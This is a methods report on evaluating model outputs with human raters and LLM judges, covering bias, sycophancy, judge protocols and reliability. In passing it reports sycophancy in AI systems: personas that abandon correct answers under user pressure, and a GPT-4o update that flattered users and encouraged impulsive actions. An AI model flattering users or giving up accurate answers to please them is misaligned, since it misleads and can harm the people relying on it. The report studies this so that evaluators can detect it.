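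Disagreement between experts can also make a model judge seem closer to expert level than it is. GDPval's automated grader, based on GPT-5, agreed with experts 66% of the time, while experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. In the simple model above, an expert gives the majority verdict 82% of the time and the grader about 74%, a gap of about 8 points rather than 5.

The grader agreed less with experts on outputs from OpenAI's more capable models. Patwardhan and colleagues connect this with models' tendency to favour their own responses. Part of the drop probably comes from the difficulty of judging strong models, whose work is harder to tell from a professional's. Experts also agreed less with one another about these models. But the grader came closest to the human level of agreement on other companies' models, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the whole drop.

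### Experts, crowds and other groups

A comparison of expert and crowd ratings of news summaries gives some support for treating one group's judgments as the truth and the other's as noise when two groups of readers disagree. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) used the 1,600 summaries in SummEval. Three people with a background in summarisation research and five crowd workers had rated each summary from 1 to 5 on four criteria. The researchers asked two open models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, for the same ratings.

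The table shows agreement with the experts' median rating as *Krippendorff's alpha*, a statistic similar to kappa that suits ratings on a scale. As with kappa, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a negative value means less than chance. The last column compares each expert with the median of the other two.

| Criterion | Crowd | Gemma 3 | Qwen 3.5 | One expert against the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
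| Coherence | 0.02 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Consistency with the article | −0.35 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| Relevance | 0.06 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Fluency | −0.39 | −0.38 | −0.19 | 0.57 |

On coherence, consistency and relevance, both models matched the experts far better than the crowd workers did. The crowd workers agreed with one another at 0.49, so they weren't answering at random. The experts' agreement was 0.41 in their first round and 0.71 after a second, corrective round. The crowd workers seem to have rated all four criteria from a single overall impression, since their ratings on different criteria agreed with each other at an average alpha of 0.45, compared with 0.05 for the experts.

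The negative values exaggerate the conflict. The experts' median rating for fluency was 5 on 86% of the summaries, and a rater who put the summaries in a similar order but gave lower marks would get a poor alpha. Both models did roughly this, and their fluency scores had a modest positive rank correlation with the experts' ratings. Asking raters which of two summaries is better avoids this problem because they don't use a rating scale. But differences in average marks can't fully explain the disagreement, because the crowd and the experts gave similar average scores for relevance and the crowd's ratings still didn't track the experts'.

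For creative writing, the 2025 evidence is more mixed. Saakyan and colleagues had GPT-5 mark original phrases and phrases that didn't fit their context, then tested whether these marks predicted readers' choices in 450 comparisons by expert writers and 450 from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena). Experts tended to prefer texts with more original phrases (an odds ratio of 1.88 for a standard difference), while the tendency was less clear among LMArena users (1.24). LMArena users tended to prefer texts with fewer ill-fitting phrases, but these phrases didn't predict the experts' choices.

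Professional writers probably care at least as much as the public about whether a phrase fits. GPT-5 was poor at finding the phrases that human writers had marked as ill-fitting, so some of what it marked may have been unusual language that casual readers dislike. The experts and the crowd also read different texts, and the gap between the two estimates for ill-fitting phrases is small enough that it could be due to chance. The study by Chakrabarty and colleagues is stronger evidence of a real difference in taste, because both groups read the same kind of excerpts under the same conditions.

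Two groups can also have different preferences when neither is more expert. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) recruited 23,404 people to compare 28 models, with quotas for 22 groups defined by country, age, ethnicity and politics. Even a project of that size has few votes from each group for each pair of models. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) used votes from the same project on 15 models, which form 105 pairs. Republicans cast 2,998 votes, or about 29 per pair. If two groups both preferred the same model 55% of the time, samples of 29 votes from each would show them preferring different models about 40% of the time. An apparent reversal between groups therefore needs a confidence interval before anyone tries to explain it.

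When groups of raters really do differ in their preferences, the overall win rate depends on who signed up. Suppose younger readers prefer the method in 70% of comparisons and older readers in 40%. A sample with equal numbers of each gives 55%, and a sample that is four-fifths older readers gives 46%. Both figures are correct for their samples, so the paper should report the win rate for each group and the mix of readers behind the overall figure.

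### Longer answers get higher ratings

In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) looked for features that people reward without naming them. They analysed PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023 in which up to four models answered the same opening prompt and the participant rated each answer from 1 to 100. The sample covers 1,396 people and 29,347 answers. They compared answers within each conversation and adjusted for the model, the position on the screen and eleven other features of the text.

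An answer one standard deviation longer than competing answers scored 5.56 points higher, the strongest association of any feature. Relevance to the prompt was associated with a 3.69-point increase, lists and headings with a 1.93-point increase, and refusals and disclaimers with a 2.14-point decrease. For comparison, the typical gap between the best-rated and worst-rated answers in a conversation was 52 points.

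This association doesn't prove that people are biased towards length, because nobody assigned the lengths at random and a longer answer may contain more that the reader wants. Half the answers in PRISM were no longer than 57 words, so there was often room to add something useful. People rated longer answers as more factual and informative, but Chen and colleagues had no independent check on whether the answers were. The association was also stronger for longer prompts and controversial topics, where a fuller answer is often appropriate. To demonstrate a bias, researchers would have to pad an answer without adding content and show that its rating rises.

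The estimated effect of length also varied from person to person, with a standard deviation about three-quarters the size of the average effect. If the effects follow a normal distribution, roughly one person in eleven prefers shorter answers, other things equal. People who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations gave length less weight. So the apparent shared bias is partly an average over different tastes.

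The practical danger is that a method makes answers longer and people rate them as better for that reason alone. Model judges may also favor longer answers, as well as flattering ones.

### Approval and accuracy

A reader can like a wrong answer, especially if it agrees with them. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave one model, GPT-5.4-mini, four personas. The "objective" persona had instructions to put accuracy before agreement while staying respectful. Two "sycophantic" personas had instructions to agree and validate, one mildly and one strongly. The baseline had no extra instructions.

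The researchers first tested the personas on factual questions while a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer. They then ran two human studies in which each participant interacted with a single persona. In one, 200 participants discussed content moderation, the four-day week and a ban on single-use plastics. In the other, 198 wrote two emails and revised them with the model's feedback.

| Persona | Correct after pressure | Correct on general knowledge, no pressure | Satisfaction compared with objective (5-point scale) | Gain in email score (0–5 scale) |
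|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | 53.0% | – | 0.34 |
| Baseline | 59.6% | 54.3% | +0.64 | 0.29 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | 53.6% | +0.47 | 0.32 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | 53.6% | +0.52 | 0.24 |

All four personas had about the same level of knowledge, but the objective one kept its correct answers far more often. In the discussions, participants found it less satisfying and less respectful than any of the others, and trusted it less than the baseline. They did not like the sycophantic personas any better than the baseline, which already agreed with users a great deal. In the writing study, a model graded the final emails, and their quality did not detectably differ between personas.

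The result does not show that people prefer wrong answers, because the accuracy figures come from factual questions and the ratings come from conversations about matters of opinion, which have no correct answer. The personas also differed in both warmth and agreement, so participants may have disliked the objective persona's manner. Still, a researcher who had only the satisfaction scores would have chosen one of the three personas that gave in more easily.

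Expert readers can also prefer a model that fails more often on harmlessness and accuracy. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) collected 26,804 blind preferences from more than 736 clinicians, who also rated answers on these two criteria. GPT-OSS-120B ranked first on preference but failed 18% of the time on each criterion. DeepSeek-Chat ranked third and failed 5% of the time on harmlessness and 3% on accuracy. Among the 12 models in the paper's main table, preference rank is almost uncorrelated with the harmlessness failure rate (about 0.1).

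That comparison is rough because the models didn't all face the same cases. Some models had to read heart traces, and every model that tried did badly. The study also found that surface features explained slightly more of the clinicians' choices than harmlessness and accuracy did. But those surface features included length, clarity and completeness, and clinicians have good reason to value the last two.

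On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and three days later began withdrawing it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The update combined several changes, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI thinks these changes together weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check.

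Before release, OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users and tracked their ratings, their choices in side-by-side comparisons and their usage. The users seemed to like it. Automated tests of the model's behaviour also looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the users' response, and later called that "the wrong call".

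The account gives no figures, so outsiders can't tell how large the users' preference was. It also comes from the company that made the mistake. Even so, it describes the set-up this report is about. Human preferences and automated tests agreed, and neither revealed the fault. The people who noticed it had spent time with the model and could say in their own words what bothered them.

### When preference is the claim

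A good reply to these concerns is that if a paper claims only that people prefer the method's output, then what people prefer determines whether the claim is true. A reader who likes long answers is not making a mistake. On this view, length and warmth are part of what the method delivers, and correcting for them would remove some of what the study was meant to measure.

Human preferences can be trusted when the readers in the study are the people the output is for and reading it gives them what they need to judge it. A bedtime story, a toast or a product slogan usually meets both conditions. If people enjoy the story, no hidden fact would show they were wrong to enjoy it.

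Human preferences fail as a measure of quality when the value of the text depends on something the reader can't see while reading. Someone who asks how to contest a parking fine can tell whether the answer is clear and friendly, but may not learn until weeks later that the deadline in it was wrong. Preferences also fail when they are short-lived. Flattery, for example, may please in one conversation but become tiresome or harmful over many. A useful test is whether readers would keep their preference after learning what a specialist knows about the two answers. If many would change it, the study shows that people prefer these answers on first reading, but gives little support to the claim that the answers are better.

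Readers may sincerely prefer the method's longer answers, but if they would like the baseline's answers just as much when it is told to write 100 more words, the method adds nothing beyond that instruction.

### What to add to the study

An expert subsample shows whether specialists and ordinary readers prefer the same method. The researchers choose some of the pairs at random, give them to people with relevant training, and report the result separately, because pooling the two groups would obscure any difference between them. In the running example, the budget might cover expert judgments on 30 of the 100 pairs. The interval around the experts' win rate would then extend about 18 percentage points either side, which is narrow enough to detect a reversal as large as the one Chakrabarty and colleagues found but too wide to detect a modest difference.

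For advice, summaries and explanations, someone should check the facts in both answers without knowing which one readers preferred. Yang and colleagues point to research on the *halo effect*, in which an overall impression affects ratings of particular qualities, so it is safer to have different people check the facts and give the preferences. The paper can then report each system's rate of serious errors beside its win rate, as Elhassan and colleagues recommend. They also tried reversing any preference in which the clinician had rated the losing answer higher on harmlessness or accuracy. This gives safety more weight in the ranking, but even the smallest difference on either criterion then overrides everything else the clinician valued. Reporting error rates and win rates separately lets readers decide how much weight to give each.

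Researchers can check how much length matters by looking at pairs in which the two answers are about equally long. Suppose the method's answer was clearly longer in 70 of the 100 pairs and won 46 of those. In the other 30, the answers were about equally long and the method won 12. The overall win rate is still 58%, but among length-matched pairs it is only 40%. With 30 pairs that figure is very uncertain, and prompts that produce answers of equal length may be unusual in other ways. A better design adds a second baseline that is instructed to write at the method's usual length. If the method beats the ordinary baseline but not the longer one, the extra length probably explains its lead.

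Graders' written reasons help explain a result and can suggest improvements. The GDPval graders had to justify their choices, and their reasons showed that GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors, while Claude, Gemini and Grok most often lost because they failed to follow instructions. A prompt that told GPT-5 to check its layout and accuracy then raised its win rate by 5 points.

People's stated reasons are less useful for revealing influences they don't notice. Chen and colleagues found that the reasons people gave for choosing an answer closely matched how they rated it on the quality they cited, but were only weakly related to measured features such as length. Someone who writes "more informative" may be describing the content, or may have assumed that a longer answer was more informative. Researchers should therefore read the reasons alongside word counts and fact checks for the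 same pairs of answers.

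## Choosing how the model judges are asked

Before a model judge compares the 600 pairs in the running example, the researchers must decide what it receives and how it may reply. These decisions can change the result. The same judge may pick the method's answer when it reads both answers together, but give the two answers equal scores when it reads them separately. The *judge protocol* consists of the format, the wording, the scale, the order of the answers, the number of runs, and the rule that turns replies into a verdict.

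### Pairwise judging in both orders

A short instruction for pairwise judging might be:

> Below are a request and two answers, A and B. Which answer would the person who made the request rather have received? Give your main reason in one sentence, then reply A, B or TIE.

A program makes this call twice for each pair. The method's answer is A in the first call and B in the second, and the program converts the letter in each reply back to the system it stands for. If both replies pick the same system, that system wins. If they pick different systems, the verdict depended on the order, and a common rule is to count the pair as a tie.

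Such splits are fairly common. In *Evidence Lock Before Commitment* (Singh, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 judged 1,500 pairs in both orders. Swapping the answers changed Claude Sonnet 4.5's verdict on 10.9% of the pairs and GPT-5's on 8.3%. Researchers also need a rule for when an answer wins in one order and ties in the other. Averaging the two calls would count this as three quarters of a win, while a stricter rule would count it as a tie.

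The wording of the tie option matters too. The instruction in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) allowed a tie only when the answers were "truly indistinguishable", which presumably produces fewer ties than neutral wording. As on MT-Bench, measured agreement is lower when ties count as a verdict. In *MindTailor* (2026), a paper on emotional support, pairs of judges agreed 66% to 76% of the time with ties included and 82% to 91% without them.

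*Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026) follows the full procedure. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 compared pairs of research ideas in both orders and named a winner or a tie on each of five criteria, such as novelty and feasibility. The paper reports the two judges' results separately.

The amount of reasoning the judge has to write out seems to matter little. Singh compared a plain request for an explanation with a detailed one for criteria and evidence from both answers. Agreement with human preferences was 75.3% with the plain request and 76.0% with the detailed one for Claude, and 75.8% and 75.6% for GPT-5. Agreement fell to 67.3% for Claude and 69.2% for GPT-5 when separate calls assessed each answer and a third call saw only those assessments. Claude also generated about five times as much text this way. The call that gives the verdict should therefore include the answers themselves.

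### Scoring one answer at a time

For pointwise judging, the instruction might be:

> Below are a request and an answer. How well does the answer serve the person who made the request? 0 means useless, 3 means adequate with clear weaknesses, and 5 means hard to improve. Reply with a number from 0 to 5. You may use decimals.

The program calls the judge once for each answer and compares the two scores. The higher score wins, and equal scores are a tie. Researchers can also report the average difference in scores, but this is not a win rate.

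Whole-number scores produce many ties. If researchers can see the probability that the model assigns to each possible score, they can average the scores, weighted by those probabilities. For example, a 60% probability of 5 and a 40% probability of 6 give a score of 5.4. This almost eliminates exact ties, so researchers should decide beforehand how small a difference they will treat as a tie.

Describing the levels of a rating scale in words helps only if the descriptions differ clearly. The 1-to-6 essay scale reproduced in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) requires "clear and consistent mastery" at level 6 and "reasonably consistent mastery" at level 5. Two careful readers could easily disagree about which one an essay shows.

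Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested whether the scoring range affects how closely model scores agree with human scores. Twelve graduate students and six models scored the same 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. The researchers compared the average human and average model scores using the *intraclass correlation*, which is 1 when the scores are identical and falls when they differ in order or level.

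| Items | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 150, from six benchmarks | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| News summaries (SummEval) | 0.582 | 0.463 | 0.567 |
| Open-ended answers (MT-Bench) | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 |

The 0–5 scale did best overall, but 0–10 did best on MT-Bench. Each benchmark supplied only 25 items, so the ranking of scales on any one benchmark could easily be due to chance. Tasks with clearer criteria, such as rating how similar two sentences are, also raised the overall figures considerably.

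The choice of scale probably matters less for comparing a method with a baseline than the table suggests. A judge that scores everything half a point too high has a lower intraclass correlation with people, but the half point cancels when the same judge scores both systems. Keeping one scale throughout matters more, because on MT-Bench the same model's scores on the three scales agreed at only 0.74 on average, even after the researchers converted them to a common range.

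### Scoring against a checklist

A checklist, often called a *rubric*, breaks quality into criteria that the judge can check one at a time. For a question about a parking fine, one call might be:

> Below are a request and an answer. Is this statement true of the answer: "It tells the reader how long they have to contest the fine"? Reply YES or NO.

Each criterion k has a weight wₖ, and gₖ is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it does not. The answer's total is

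w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + wₘgₘ

and the answer with the higher total wins. Equal totals are a tie, which happens often when the criteria are so general that both answers meet them.

A poor checklist can be worse than none. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways of generating checklists, using GPT-4o as the judge. On pairs from Chatbot Arena, GPT-4o agreed with people 67.1% of the time without a checklist, but only 55.2% of the time with a checklist that a model had written from the prompt alone. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult questions on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code, this kind of checklist lowered GPT-4o's score from 55.6% to 42.9%.

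The team then refined the criteria. A model saw eight sample answers and split any criterion that more than two of them met, because such a criterion does little to distinguish answers. The team removed overlapping criteria and any that favoured a weaker model's answer over a stronger model's. They also gave less weight to correlated criteria, so that a list with three criteria about clear structure would not count structure three times. Agreement rose to 73.7% on the Chatbot Arena pairs and 73.3% on JudgeBench. Removing criteria that favour the weaker model assumes that the stronger model writes the better answer, which would be risky if the method under test made a weak model write better.

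Expert-written lists don't always solve the problem. Yang and colleagues found that comparing legal work had an advantage over scoring it against expert checklists, both for attorneys and for all eight model judges. When the attorneys scored outputs meant to differ in quality, their scores on individual criteria tied in about three quarters of comparisons. In a pilot, Anand found that one overall score separated systems about four times as well as a checklist.

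*SoK* (2026), a review of methods for grading legal answers, suggests that persuasiveness and judgment may be hard to grade with criteria fixed in advance. The same is probably true of humour in a story. But a checklist shows why an answer lost, and it may reduce the advantage of long answers. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), long answers gained no advantage when judges scored them against a rubric.

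### Judging against a reference answer

The judge can also receive a good answer to the same prompt:

> Below are a request, an expert's answer, and two other answers, A and B. Use the expert's answer to check facts and to see what a full answer might cover. Don't mark an answer down for taking a different approach from the expert's. Which is better, A or B? Reply with A, B or TIE.

The program runs both orders and turns the replies into a verdict as in ordinary pairwise judging. A pointwise version is also possible.

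Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, tested whether reference answers help model judges, using 11 fairly small open models and five sets of human-labelled pairs. With a simple pairwise instruction, the judges agreed with the human labels 72.3% of the time on average. Adding an answer from GPT-4o as a reference raised agreement only to 74.0%, but adding detailed directions on how to use the reference raised it to 79.1%. With GPT-4o as the judge, the gain was under one point (86.9% to 87.6%). GPT-4o had written those references itself, so they probably gave it little new information. References edited by people did help strong judges on a set of deliberately misleading pairs.

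References are harder to use for open-ended output, because a judge that rewards similarity to the reference can penalize good answers that differ from it, as BLEU and ROUGE do. When Shi and colleagues asked GPT-4o which answer was more similar to the reference, its agreement with people fell to 84.6%. Judges may also disregard a reference that contradicts what they learned in training, as *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) found using factual questions with deliberately altered reference answers.

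### Why more prompts cannot remove a judge's leaning

Suppose a judge favors numbered lists more than other judges do, and the method uses them more than the baseline does. As a result, the judge consistently scores the method 0.3 points higher than other judges would. Random variation may hide this difference if the researchers use only ten prompts. Using ten thousand would give them a very precise estimate of the method's score, but the estimate would still be 0.3 points too high.

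Anand measured how large such leanings are. The study used 42 systems, made from 14 models with three prompt set-ups each, and questions from three public benchmarks plus a fourth set that Anand had chosen because systems differed on it. Nine judges scored each answer from 0 to 5, three times. Because every judge scored every system on the same questions, Anand could split each score into parts:

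score = μ + s + i + j + si + sj + ij + sij + e

Here μ is the overall average, s is the system's general quality, i is how high answers to that item (prompt) tend to score, and j is the judge's leniency. The combined terms are *interactions*, where si is a system's particular strength on a prompt, sj is a judge's particular leaning towards a system, ij is a judge's leniency on a prompt, and sij is what depends on all three at once. The term e is the variation between runs.

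When two systems answer the same prompts and face the same judges, i, j and ij affect both equally and cancel. The other terms don't. Write σ² for the variance of each term, and let there be nᵢ prompts, nⱼ judges and nᵣ runs. The error variance of a system's average score is then

σ²ₑᵣᵣₒᵣ = σ²ₛᵢ/nᵢ + σ²ₛⱼ/nⱼ + σ²ₛᵢⱼ/(nᵢnⱼ) + σ²ₑ/(nᵢnⱼnᵣ)

and the reliability of the comparison is the share of variance that comes from the systems themselves:

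reliability = σ²ₛ / (σ²ₛ + σ²ₑᵣᵣₒᵣ)

The number of prompts appears in every error term except σ²ₛⱼ/nⱼ. With one judge and an unlimited supply of prompts, the other terms shrink to zero and reliability approaches a ceiling:

ceiling = σ²ₛ / (σ²ₛ + σ²ₛⱼ)

On MT-Bench, one judge and 30 prompts gave a reliability of 0.46. By the formula, 300 prompts would raise it to about 0.58, but adding more could never raise it above 0.60. A common minimum for reliability is 0.8.

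### How the ceilings depend on the judges and the instruction

Anand included three of the nine judges to see how much the choice of judges matters. These were a deliberately weak model, an older model, and a second copy of one judge accessed through a different provider. The main result uses the other six, all current models. The table gives the ceiling for one judge and the number of judges needed to reach 0.8 with 30 prompts and three runs.

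| Questions | Ceiling, all nine judges | Judges needed | Ceiling, six current judges | Judges needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.600 | 25 | 0.798 | 5 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.706 | 7 | 0.829 | 3 |
| Anand's selected questions | 0.746 | 2 | 0.929 | 1 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.792 | 2 | 0.918 | 1 |

None of the four sets of questions reaches 0.8 with all nine judges, but three do with only the six current judges. A ceiling therefore depends on both the questions and the judges, and it means little unless the author says which judges were used.

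The systems' share of score variance also depends on which systems are compared. When Anand kept only ten current frontier models, it fell from 4.5% to 2.8% on MT-Bench. A method and its baseline are usually at least as similar as two frontier models, so the table may overstate the share for them.

The instruction given to the judges also mattered. Anand rescored MT-Bench answers with the benchmark's own template, a 1–10 scale, and reference answers for the mathematics, reasoning and coding questions. On matched data from eight judges, the ceiling rose from 0.623 to 0.798 and the number of judges needed fell from 18 to 3, with no extra calls. But Anand made all three changes at once, so we can't tell how much each contributed, and the reference answers covered questions that usually have a correct answer. A researcher who judges stories may gain much less from copying the template and scale.

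High reliability doesn't guarantee validity. On SummEval, Anand went from one judge and 10 articles to nine judges and 50 articles. Reliability rose from 0.71 to 0.96, but the rank correlation with experts rose only from 0.60 to 0.71.

### The pairwise ceiling and the advantage of coming first

Anand ran a smaller pairwise experiment in which four judges compared each of 12 systems against GPT-4o mini on 24 prompts, twice in each order. The combined analysis excluded one system because its data were incomplete. The single-judge ceiling was 0.986, with an interval from 0.934 to 1. Without the oldest models, it was still 0.954 to 0.974. The judges agreed far more about the systems when asked which answer was better than when asked for a score.

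The ceiling of 0.986 is high because these systems were so unequal, with win rates against GPT-4o mini ranging from 10% to 87%. It doesn't mean that one judge can detect almost any difference. The variance was 0.0801 for the systems and 0.0011 for the judges' leanings, or standard deviations of about 28 and 3.3 percentage points. A leaning of 3 points hardly affects a ranking of such different systems, but it matters a great deal when a method's true advantage is 5 points.

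Anand also calculates the smallest difference between two systems that a study can reliably detect, as 1.96 × √(2σ²ₑᵣᵣₒᵣ). With one judge and unlimited prompts, the only remaining error comes from the leaning, so the smallest detectable difference is 1.96 × √(2 × 0.0011), or about 9 points. Anand's set-up therefore could not reliably detect most published gains in win rate, even with hundreds of prompts.

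In the running example, a bias of this size could move the judge's 66% by six or seven points in either direction, and judging more prompts wouldn't correct it. The error could be even larger because the method is compared directly with the baseline. If the judge is biased against the baseline's style, that bias cancels when two systems are each compared with the same baseline, but it doesn't cancel here. The 3.3-point figure is only a rough guide because it comes from four judges.

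The order of the answers had a larger effect. A system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first than when it came second. If researchers always put the method first, they would inflate its win rate by about half of that, or 4.3 points, compared with the average of the two orders. The advantage varied between systems and reached 25 points for one, so subtracting the same correction for every system would not be enough. Judging each pair in both orders removes the average effect for each system.

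### Pairwise verdicts are easier to distract

Anand's results favour pairwise judging, but Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues had earlier found a serious weakness in it. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), they had four open models from the Llama and Qwen families judge pairs of MT-Bench answers. Another model then rewrote the losing answer in each pair to sound more assertive, elaborate or flattering, with instructions not to change any facts, even to correct errors.

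When the judges compared the answers again in pairs, the rewritten one won in about 35% of cases. Under pointwise judging, with scores from 1 to 7, the verdict changed in only 9%. The three kinds of rewriting had almost the same effect, and the larger judges were about as easy to distract as the smaller ones. Making the answers of the three lowest-ranked models more assertive moved those models considerably higher in a pairwise ranking.

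A second test used requests with three formatting rules that a program could check. When both answers followed all the rules and differed only in style, pointwise scores were equal 85% to 93% of the time. Pairwise judges called a tie in only 2% to 7% of cases, although their instructions allowed ties and told them to assess only the formatting. When one answer broke a rule but sounded more assertive, pairwise judges often preferred it, while pointwise judges were about as accurate as before.

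*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports a similar pattern without any planted features. Two small OpenAI models gave pairs of answers average scores that differed by less than 0.4 on a 10-point scale. When the models compared the two answers in a pair directly, they still picked a winner, and often picked the other answer when asked again.

Some of the changed verdicts in the MT-Bench test may have been justified, because a strong model's rewrite could improve a clumsy answer. The judges were also older open models, and newer ones may be less affected by distractions. Formatting rules also suit pointwise judging because each answer either follows them or doesn't, while nobody can check whether a story is moving in the same way.

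### How both findings can be true

Pairwise judging removes much of the noise that hides small differences. The judge compares two answers to the same prompt, so the result doesn't depend on how it interprets a score of 4. It has a good chance of detecting that one answer is slightly better, but it will also detect that one merely sounds more confident. Because it must pick a winner, either difference can decide the verdict.

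Suppose a judge would rate one answer 4.1 and the other 4.2 if it could give fractional scores. With whole-number pointwise scores, both get 4 and the pair is a tie. In a direct comparison, the second answer may win nearly every time. This sensitivity is useful if the extra 0.1 comes from a clearer explanation, but misleading if it comes from a bolder tone.

Anand's ceiling can't distinguish these cases. If all the judges favour confident answers, a system that writes confidently will score well with all of them. The analysis counts only disagreement between judges as a leaning, so it treats this advantage as part of the system's quality, σ²ₛ. A shared bias can therefore raise the ceiling. In Anand's pointwise data from the public benchmarks, answer length explained 13% to 17% of the variance between systems.

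People also tend to favor longer answers. Yang and colleagues had attorneys rejudge 300 earlier pairs after a model rewrote the lower-quality answer to be longer than the better one. The better answer's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. Yang and colleagues estimate that about two thirds of its original advantage over 50% was associated with length, though a longer legal answer may also contain more useful analysis.

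### Choosing protocols for the running example

The costs below are for 600 pairs with one run. Pairwise and pointwise judging need the same number of calls, but each pairwise call includes twice as much text.

| Protocol | What it detects | What it misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise, both orders | Small differences and overall preference | Whether a difference is in substance or style, and whether both answers are poor | 1,200 calls with two answers each |
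| Pointwise | Clear faults and the general level of each system | Small differences, which often become ties | 1,200 calls with one answer each |
| Checklist | Specific errors and omissions, and reasons for a loss | Qualities that nobody listed | 12,000 short calls for ten separate criteria, plus writing and checking the lists |
| Reference answer | Factual errors and missing content, especially with weaker judges | Good answers that take another approach | 1,200 calls with three answers each, plus 600 reference answers |

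The main protocol should be pairwise judging in both orders. The human readers compared the same two answers, so their verdicts and the judge's will measure the same kind of thing. The judge should get the same question as the readers and, like them, have to pick one answer. When the two orders give different winners, a third call with the answers in random order can settle the pair. At the rates Singh found, this would add about 50 to 65 calls. The researchers should report how many pairs needed a third call, because the final verdicts don't show how often the first two calls disagreed.

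Pointwise scoring, in which the judge rates each output alone from 0 to 5, with a description of each level and decimals allowed, is a good second protocol because irrelevant features sway the judge less than in direct comparisons. If the method wins 66% of direct comparisons but its average score is no higher than the baseline's, its advantage may be real but small, or may come mostly from style. The researchers should then read some of the pairs on which the two protocols disagree. They should keep the pairwise result as the main one whatever the scores show.

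If some prompts ask for advice that could be wrong, it is worth adding a short checklist for those prompts, preferably one that a specialist has reviewed. Reference answers are harder to justify, because writing 600 of them would cost far more than the human study and they may not help a strong judge much.

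## Testing each judge for bias and repeatability

In the running example, the model judge preferred the method's answer in 66% of 600 pairs. The method's answers may be better, or the judge may have a bias that favours them, such as a bias towards longer answers or the answer shown first. Five tests can expose such biases. Most need only a few hundred extra calls to the judge, and the main protocol already supplies the data for the swap test. The warning signs below are rules of thumb.

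| Test | Procedure | Measure | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the call | Send 50 pairs five times each, in the same order | Share of runs that match a pair's most common verdict | Clearly below 95% |
| Swap the answers | Judge every pair in both orders | Share of pairs on which the winner changes, and which position gains | One position gains on most of those pairs |
| Control the length | Look at pairs of similar length, then pad 50 answers without adding content | How often the judge and people choose the longer or padded answer | The judge chooses it more often than people do |
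| Change the model family | Give the same pairs to a judge unrelated to either system | Difference between the two win rates | The method's lead shrinks a lot |
| Plant a defect | Damage 50 good answers and make harmless edits to 50 others | How often each edited answer loses to its original | Damaged answers often win, or harmless edits often lose |

*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) presents free software that generates and runs such tests for any combination of judge model and rubric.

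### Repeat the call

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a judge can give different verdicts on the same pair. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, two small OpenAI models compared 29 pairs of good answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of the runs disagreed with the pair's most common verdict. The average was 23.6% in about half of the pairs and 2.9% in the rest.

The study then used the majority verdict from the 50 runs as the reference and calculated how many runs a majority vote would need to reproduce it. A single run matched the reference 86.6% of the time. Matching it with 95% probability took 11 runs on average, but even 50 runs were not enough for the unstable pairs.

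These judges could declare a tie, but they mostly named a winner even when they scored the answers almost equally. Repeating the call 11 times makes such a verdict more stable, but it can still mean very little because the difference between the answers is no larger.

These rates are probably higher than most researchers will see, because the pairs were deliberately close and some of the changes came from randomly varying the order of the answers between runs. Lowering the *temperature*, the setting that controls the randomness of a model's choices, to zero reduced the disagreement from 13.3% to 2.8% for one judge and from 13.9% to 7.9% for the other. Norman and colleagues also tested 17 judges at a temperature of zero, and between 94% and 99.5% of those judges' runs on MT-Bench matched the majority verdict. They turned off caching, because a system that returns a stored reply will look perfectly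 repeatable.

A researcher who wants a win rate does not need 11 runs per pair. If a single run matches the settled verdict with probability r, and its errors are equally likely to favour either system, then

measured margin = (2r − 1) × settled margin

If r is 0.866, a settled win rate of 70% would appear as about 65%. Random errors of this kind make a lead look smaller, but they can't create one. Judging 600 pairs eleven times in each order would take 13,200 calls, and it would usually be better to use those calls to judge more prompts.

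### Swap the answers

Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges from nine providers in March and April 2026, collecting about 541,000 judgments on three benchmarks. They measured position bias as how far the first answer's share of wins was from 0.5. On MT-Bench, this bias ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a bias of 0.125, which shows that judges from the same company can differ greatly.

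The two most biased judges were also the two most repeatable. Qwen 3 8B had a test-retest reliability of 0.992 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had 0.988, where 1 is perfect. A judge can be both biased and repeatable, since one that always chose the first answer would repeat itself perfectly. Researchers who report only repeatability could therefore recommend one of the most biased judges.

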